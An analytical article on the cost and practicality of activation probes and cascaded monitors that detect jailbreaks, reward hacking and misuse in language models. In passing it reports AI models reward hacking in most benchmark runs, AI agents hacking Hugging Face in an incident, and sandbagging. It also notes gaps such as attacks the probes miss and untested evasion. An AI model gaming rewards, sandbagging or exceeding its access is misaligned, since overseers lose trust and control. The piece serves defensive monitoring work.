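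A cascade saves money but misses the attacks that its probes don't flag. Suppose that 100 of a million exchanges are malicious, that the probes catch 93 of them, and that the premium monitor detects every attack it checks. Running the premium monitor on everything catches all 100 for $200,000, while the cascade catches 93 for about $11,200. Catching the other seven therefore costs about $27,000 extra per attack. An operator might pay that much to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon, but probably not to stop it from writing a phishing email.

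McKenzie and colleagues limit the cost differently, by sending a language model only a fixed percentage of cases, those the probe classifies with the least confidence. This makes the cost predictable, but during a wave of attacks there might be more suspicious cases than the fixed percentage covers.

The formula gives a very different result when the behaviour is common. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score on a task by exploiting flaws in how the task is set or graded. Kimi K3 and two other open models reward hacked in 50% to 96% of their runs on three benchmarks. Even a perfect probe would send at least half of those runs to review. If reviewing a run cost as much as reviewing an exchange, review with the premium monitor would cost $100,000 per million runs.

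Agent runs usually cost more than that to monitor, because a text monitor's cost rises with every token it reads. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an extreme case. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence. That is about $300 per transcript, although the money also paid for work on other files. Routine monitoring would be less thorough and less expensive. A probe's cost also grows with transcript length, but it starts far lower.

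### Access to the model

All these savings require a probe inside the server that runs the model. A customer who uses a model through an API receives only text, not activations, so they can't install a probe. They could run a separate open model just for its activations, but this requires the same extra model pass that made Hidden State Guard slow.

Because Kimi K3's weights are public, any company that hosts the model can add probes. But hosting it is expensive, since its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. The probes are therefore cheap only for someone who already has a reason to run the model.

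The host also needs software that can extract the activations. To collect them from Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model with a trillion parameters, Goodfire had to modify SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Such programs mix tokens from different users in one batch, cut long prompts into pieces and split the model across several GPUs, so Goodfire's version had to match each activation to its text.

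Goodfire was processing existing text, so it did not need CUDA graphs, which are prerecorded sequences of GPU operations. They help mainly when a model writes a reply one token at a time. A monitor that reads the reply as the model writes it would have to work with CUDA graphs or lose some speed.

### A new probe for each model version

A provider needs a new probe for every new model, because a probe works only on the model it was trained on. A text classifier is easier to reuse across models. Anthropic, for example, used classifiers built on Haiku 4.5 to guard both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5.

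Refitting a probe to a new model takes little computation if the provider has kept the labelled text. The provider runs the text through the new model once and fits new weights. For 70,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, that is 70 million tokens, which cost $70 to process at a dollar per million. Choosing a new threshold and testing the new probe against attackers take much more work. The old threshold may not work for the new model. The UK AI Security Institute found that its sandbagging scores shifted between models.

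These fixed costs matter most for small services. If $B$ is the cost of building and testing a probe for one model version, the probe pays for itself after

$$n = \frac{B}{c_{\text{reviewer}} - (c_{\text{probe}} + f \cdot c_{\text{reviewer}})}$$

million exchanges, with the other costs given per million. Suppose $B$ is $50,000 and $f$ is 5.5%. Compared with running the premium monitor on everything, the probe pays for itself after about 265,000 exchanges. Compared with the cheaper monitor, it takes about 10 million. A company with a few thousand exchanges a day might well replace its model before reaching that number, and would do better to buy the cheaper monitor.

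### How many labelled examples a probe needs

Unlike a prompted language model, which needs only instructions, a probe needs labelled examples. JBShield used 90 prompts, Google DeepMind 3,175, and Reflection AI over a million pieces of sessions. Cunningham and colleagues' earlier study used about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, which Claude models wrote from a set of rules. A fine-tuned text classifier also needs labelled examples, so labelling makes probes more expensive only relative to prompted models.

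When a new kind of attack appears, a provider may have only two or three real examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) studies this situation with two substitute tasks, detecting spam from the activations of Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers from those of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained each probe on one to ten positive examples (spam or dishonest answers). They compared using an equal number of negative examples with using all they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

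Using all the negative examples usually worked better. For the five best probe designs, it raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by 9 percentage points on spam and 3 on honesty, and raised AUROC by about 0.05 on both. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared. To stop the negatives from dominating, the researchers gave the positives and negatives equal total weight when they trained linear probes. With three spam emails and 1,750 normal ones, each spam email counts 583 times as much as a normal one.

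This is convenient for a monitor, because harmless traffic is plentiful. Doubling the number of positives with new spam written by GPT-4o mini also helped, about as much as doubling it with real spam. Using synthetic spam to multiply the positives by ten or twenty made the results worse, and Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to learn the style of the generated text.

For jailbreaks, the tests do not fully support the claim in the paper's title. They used spam, a concept language models have already learned, and the researchers kept only emails that the model could already classify correctly. Nobody was trying to evade the probes. The extra negative examples lowered recall by 3 points on spam text messages, which the probes had not been trained on. The five best designs were picked in hindsight, and a provider with three examples of an attack would have trouble identifying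 them in advance.

Another option is to use more computation and fewer labels. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, added a description of the monitoring task to the model's input and trained a probe on the resulting activations. A shorter post on the same work, *Investigating task specific prompts and sparse autoencoders*, reports that this combination needs little data and generalises well. However, the model has to process the added text at every check. In Anthropic's earlier study, a similar probe used 3% as much computation as the guarded model, about 30 times as much as an ordinary probe.

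### Storing activations

A probe in use can discard each activation after scoring it, but researchers often store activations for training. To train a sparse autoencoder, which needs far more data than a probe, Goodfire collected activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens. The activations took up about 33 terabytes after compression, while the text itself would take about 12 gigabytes at roughly four bytes per token.

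Even so, a probe on all layers can run into the same problem. In a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, one token's activations across all layers take 207 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. Storing them for 70 million training tokens would take 14.5 terabytes. Averaging the activations over each prompt would reduce this to 14.5 gigabytes for 70,000 prompts, but a probe trained that way can't learn which tokens were harmful. Google DeepMind's 22-fold increase in training cost for long prompts also came mostly from moving activations.

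The cheapest option is to keep the labelled text and recompute the activations when a new probe needs them. The provider has to recompute them for each new model anyway.

### The price of a false flag

McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe rated the sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes, apparently because of the word "emergency". If a reviewer clears a harmless exchange like this, the operator pays for the review and the user may notice a short delay. If the service refuses instead, the user gets no answer.

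Suppose that each wrongful refusal costs the operator 50 cents in complaints and lost customers. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, about the most that Anthropic's trial allows for, a million exchanges would produce 500 wrongful refusals and $250 of damage, which is more than the $185 cost of Goodfire's probes. If a service skipped the review and refused the 5.5% of exchanges that the probes flagged, the damage would be about $27,500, compared with $11,000 for premium review of the same exchanges.

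Premium review costs 20 cents per exchange. If nearly all flags are false and the reviewer clears most of the harmless cases, premium review is worth buying when a wrongful refusal does more than 20 cents of damage. For the cheaper monitor, the threshold is about half a cent.
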